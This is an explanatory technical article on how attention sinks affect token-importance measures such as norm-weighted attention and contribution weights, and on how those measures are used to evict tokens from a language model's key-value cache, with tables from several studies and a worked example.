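Part of the benefit of value norms may come from comparing heads rather than tokens. Attention weights sum to 1 in every head, so a token can score as high in a head whose vectors are all short as in one whose vectors are long. Norm weighting corrects this when a ranking pools the heads of a layer. Cunningham and Muça Cirone take the small gain from the third measure as a sign that a head's influence on its layer matters too. But at any one position, the divisor is the same for every head and token in the layer, so dividing by it only gives more weight to positions where the layer's output is short.

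When a single value vector is set to zero, the head's output changes by exactly that token's weighted vector, so norm-weighted attention already gives the size of the change. But the tests remove many tokens at once, and the removed vectors can partly cancel. Suppose a head adds (1, 3), (1, −3), (2, 0) and (2, 0) from four words, for an output of (6, 0). The first two have the largest norms, about 3.2 each, but removing both changes the output by only 2 because their second components cancel. The other two have norms of 2 but larger contribution weights, and removing both changes the output by 4. Contribution weights, which account for direction, may therefore do better in the tests because many tokens are removed at once, and they may be no better for a single token.

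### The sinks are missing from the main test

The main tests never remove sinks, which Cunningham and Muça Cirone identify by a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the BOS token. They argue that removing sinks disproportionately harms the rankings based on attention and norms, and would confuse a comparison meant to be about meaningful words. That is reasonable for their purpose, but sinks are the tokens for which raw attention and norm weighting differ most.

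When sinks could be removed too, removing tokens in order of raw attention made the models collapse at once. Contribution weights ranked the sinks lower, and the damage grew more gradually. Cunningham and Muça Cirone conclude that raw attention wrongly identifies sinks as the most critical tokens. But the test favors the measure whose top-ranked tokens do the most damage when removed, and raw attention did better by that standard here.

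Either sinks are critical, or setting their value vectors to zero is a poor test of their importance, perhaps because it removes a constant that later layers depend on. If the test is poor for sinks, it could have the same problem for ordinary tokens, to a lesser degree. The deletion tests thus support ranking ordinary tokens by norm weighting, and even more by direction, but they don't confirm the low rank that both measures give to sinks.

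### How much each factor accounts for

Cunningham and Muça Cirone also tested how well parts of the contribution weight predict the whole. For Llama-3.1-8B on web text, they took one of the three factors (attention weight, relative norm and cosine) or the product of two, scaled it by a single fitted coefficient, and calculated how much of the variance in contribution weights it explained. Each fit used 5 million sampled values.

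| Factors | All tokens | First token | Later tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 5.5% | 7.9% | 44.9% |
| Norm | 0.0% | 2.7% | 0.0% |
| Cosine | 3.6% | 51.8% | 2.8% |
| Weight × norm | 48.9% | 15.7% | 57.9% |
| Weight × cosine | 30.5% | 61.1% | 83.4% |
| Norm × cosine | 2.0% | 72.5% | 2.1% |

The weight explains far less across all tokens than across the later ones alone. The first token has very large weights but modest contributions, so a single coefficient can't fit both it and the later tokens well. Multiplying the weight by the norm removes much of this mismatch. Among the later tokens, the norm adds only 13 percentage points to what the weight explains, while the cosine adds more than 38. The figures for the maths problems were almost the same.

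Norm weighting thus mainly corrects the sink's column and changes the rest of the map much less. The entropy of the maps, which is higher when weight is more spread out, is consistent with this. In Llama-3.1-8B, norm weighting raises the average entropy from 1.21 to 2.30, since the sink no longer dominates. With the first token left out, norm weighting barely changes the average entropy, from 2.61 to 2.58, while contribution weights lower it to 2.27.

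The regression doesn't show what the model needs, because its target is Cunningham and Muça Cirone's own measure. If the target had been weight times relative norm, those two factors would have explained it fully and the cosine would have looked irrelevant. The target can also be negative, while weight times norm cannot, so some of the cosine's advantage comes from supplying the sign.

### Deciding what a model can forget

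Engineers rank tokens to save memory. A generative model stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens in a key-value cache so that it doesn't have to recompute them, and this cache grows with the text. *DropKV* (Zhang, Gurses and colleagues, 2026) reports that the small model Phi-3-mini needs about 48 gigabytes of cache for a text of 128,000 tokens, compared with roughly 7 for the model itself. Many methods therefore evict the tokens that seem least important. Early methods measured importance by attention alone.

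Guo, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2024), in *Attention Score is not All You Need for Token Importance Indicator*, multiplied the attention score by the norm of the value vector before the output projection. They used the ℓ1 norm, which is the sum of the absolute values of the entries. They added this factor to two existing methods, H2O, which totals the attention a token has received so far, and Scissorhands, which counts only recent attention. The table shows the average score over 16 long-text tasks when the cache could hold half the prompt:

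| Model | Full cache | H2O | H2O with norm | Scissorhands | Scissorhands with norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 32.7 | 31.8 | 32.2 | 31.7 | 32.4 |
| Vicuna-7B | 31.8 | 30.5 | 31.5 | 29.7 | 31.3 |

Weighting attention by the norm improved results on 12 to 14 of the 16 tasks, depending on the model and method. The choice of norm made little difference. On four question-answering tasks with Llama, the average was 28.0 with the ℓ1 norm, 27.7 with the Euclidean norm, and 27.1 with attention alone.

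However, the new score alone would have evicted the sinks, whose value norms were close to zero in most heads. Guo, Kamigaito and Watanabe knew that this would shift attention to the remaining tokens and harm the model, so they always kept the first 20 tokens in Llama and the first 40 in Vicuna. The original methods, which rank tokens by attention, had no such rule. They would keep the sinks anyway, but might evict other tokens from the opening, which may contain instructions. Some of the improvement could therefore come from keeping the start of the prompt rather than from the norms.

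### Why eviction differs from zeroing a value

Eviction removes a token's key as well as its value, so it has the same effect on a head as blocking attention to the token. Zhang and colleagues give the exact change in a head's output o when it loses token j:

change = a(i, j) / (1 − a(i, j)) × (o − f(xⱼ))

The following table applies this to the sink and two words from the worked example of norm weighting, where the vectors are (−0.1, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 4) and the output is (0.22, 0.20):

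| Token | Attention weight | Change if its value is zeroed | Change if it is evicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sink | 0.80 | 0.08 | 1.51 |
| Word A | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| Word B | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Norm-weighted attention, in the third column, closely estimates the effect of evicting either word but understates the effect of evicting the sink by a factor of nearly 20. When a sink has a short vector, zeroing that vector changes the output little, even though evicting the sink changes it a lot.

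The formula also shows when a token with a long vector is dispensable. If every token had the vector (5, 0), evicting one would change nothing, because the remaining tokens would still produce (5, 0), yet norm weighting would give each token a large value. *ReST-KV* (2026) similarly treats a token as unimportant if the remaining tokens can reconstruct the output. Because the formula depends on the difference between o and f(xⱼ), adding a constant to every f(x) doesn't change the result, so the formula avoids the arbitrary zero point that affects norm-weighted attention in models with biases.

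Feng, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *CriticalKV*, arrived at norm weighting by a different route. They derived an upper limit on how far eviction can change the output. If the kept tokens hold a share σ of the original attention, this limit falls by

(2 − 1/σ) × Σ a(i, j) ‖f(xⱼ)‖

where the sum covers the kept tokens and the norm is again ℓ1. When σ is more than half, keeping the tokens with the largest weighted norms lowers the limit. When σ is less than half, the first factor is negative and the argument fails. Feng and colleagues therefore fill part of the cache with the tokens that have the highest raw attention, which will usually include any strong sink, and use weighted norms only for the rest. Adding this procedure to three eviction methods cut the loss in performance by more than half on average, over 29 datasets and three models. It also reduced the change in output in more than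 92 percent of the heads in a Llama model.

Akulov, Sana and colleagues (2025) had less success with norm weighting in *KVCompose*. Multiplying their attention scores by value norms, measured before or after the output projection, gave modest gains for Qwen models in some settings but clearly worsened Llama-3.1-8B, so they went back to attention alone. Their scoring rule reserves no places for sinks, so norm weighting may have evicted the sinks in Llama. That would explain the worse results, but Akulov and colleagues did not investigate the cause.

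Zhang and colleagues compared several of these approaches on RULER, a set of retrieval and reasoning tasks, with texts of 128,000 tokens and a cache that held only 5 percent of them:

| How the method ranks tokens | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No eviction | 84.8 | 87.0 | 89.0 |
| Attention (SnapKV) | 79.6 | 76.7 | 77.7 |
| Attention, then weighted norm (CriticalKV) | 78.7 | 77.4 | 78.1 |
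| Change if evicted (DropKV) | 82.0 | 83.8 | 85.4 |

Here, value norms made almost no difference, while the exact change in output improved on attention alone by 2 to 8 points. Feng and colleagues found a large effect from the norms, but under different conditions. Their main result is for a cache that holds 40 percent of the text, and they compress the text before the model sees the question.

DropKV scores each token as if it were the only one evicted, although evicted tokens can interact. On sets small enough for Zhang and colleagues to try every combination, its choices typically changed the output by at most 1.16 times as much as the best possible choice. This suggests that its main advantage over norm weighting comes from measuring the right operation, eviction. *MomentKV* (2026) expresses the effect of evicting many tokens as the attention they held, multiplied by the difference between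 their average value vector and that of the kept tokens. A sink's value vector can be short and still differ greatly from the kept tokens' average, so this product can still be large.

### A sink among the most-attended tokens

Many tools for interpreting or compressing models use only the few tokens that receive the most attention. Mudarisov and colleagues tested whether such tokens form a coherent group. At the last position of a text, they selected the N tokens with the highest attention weights and summed their weighted value vectors. They checked whether the selected tokens' vectors lay closer to this sum than the others did. Their score is 1 when the two groups separate perfectly.

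Including the sink roughly halved the score across five models. The effect was largest for N between 8 and 32, a range that pruning methods often use. In Llama-3.2-1B, with N at 16, the score was about 0.6 without the sink and 0.15 with it. Mudarisov and colleagues conclude that it is a mistake to treat the most-attended tokens as all relevant in the same way.

Much of this drop probably occurs because the sink's vector is short. Hundreds of unselected tokens also have weighted vectors close to zero, because their attention weights are tiny, so a sphere around the sum that is large enough to reach the sink will also include many of them. The score can show that a sink differs from the other selected tokens, but not that it is unimportant, and Mudarisov and colleagues warn against reading it as a measure of causal relevance. It is safer to examine the sink separately and rank the other tokens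 without it than to let it rank first.

### Reading a map with a bright first column

Suppose a generative model reads "The dog dropped the ball because it was tired", with a BOS token in front, and the map of one head has a bright first column. Let f(BOS) be (−0.1, 0), f(dog) (2, 0) and f(ball) (0, 4), and ignore the other words, whose weights are negligible. The table follows two rows of the map:

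| Token being updated | Attended token | Attention weight | Weighted norm | Share of summed norms | Contribution weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| because | BOS | 0.98 | 0.098 | 62% | 99% |
| because | dog | 0.01 | 0.020 | 13% | −20% |
| because | ball | 0.01 | 0.040 | 25% | 21% |
| it | BOS | 0.80 | 0.080 | 14% | −20% |
| it | dog | 0.15 | 0.300 | 52% | 75% |
| it | ball | 0.05 | 0.200 | 34% | 45% |

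The weights alone show that BOS is the best match for the queries of both words. They also show that 20 percent of the attention from "it" goes to the two nouns, compared with 2 percent from "because", which suggests that the head reads information from the nouns at "it". They don't show that the model uses BOS to interpret "it", or that the head does nothing at either position.

Value norms show that the bright BOS column adds very little to the head's output. At "it", using the numbers from the earlier example, BOS supplies only 14 percent of the summed norms. At "because", its share is still 62 percent, and only the absolute lengths show how little the head adds there. The three norms sum to 0.158, compared with 0.58 at "it", so the head's output at "because" can't be longer than 0.158, whatever the directions of the vectors.

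When the vectors' directions are included, the head's output is 0.09 long at "because" and 0.30 long at "it". If the existing vector at each word is 3 units long, these outputs are about 3 percent and 10 percent of its length, so the head does almost nothing at "because" but makes a real update at "it". The contribution weights also show that the BOS contribution points against the output at "it" but supplies 99 percent of the output at "because", although the BOS vector is the same in both rows. This sink therefore cannot be described simply as suppressing the words. Its 99 percent share at "because" is not a sign of importance either, because the output there is so small.

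Taking direction into account can raise a sink's share. In the 1-billion-parameter Llama that Cunningham and Muça Cirone measured, the first token's share was 14.7 percent after norm weighting, but its average contribution weight was 24.3 percent.

Showing whether the model's predictions depend on the sink requires an intervention, since these numbers don't measure that. Setting f(BOS) to zero would test whether later layers use the BOS vector, while blocking attention to BOS would test whether the head needs somewhere to put its attention. At "because", blocking attention to BOS would split the attention equally between "dog" and "ball" and give an output of (1, 2), about 25 times as long as before. This would be a large change in the head's output, but only running the model can show whether the predicted next word would also change.

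We also need an intervention to find out whether the head's reading of "dog" matters. In a deep layer, the vector at "dog" already contains information from earlier words, so the column doesn't isolate the word itself. Other heads may supply the same information, or later layers may not use it. The same uncertainty applies to whole heads. Mudarisov and colleagues grouped heads by the token with the largest weighted norm and used the groups to guide pruning, but the method was not consistently better than simpler rules. In Gemma-7B, they had to exempt one first-layer head from pruning because removing it did exceptional damage, which the averages for its group had hidden.
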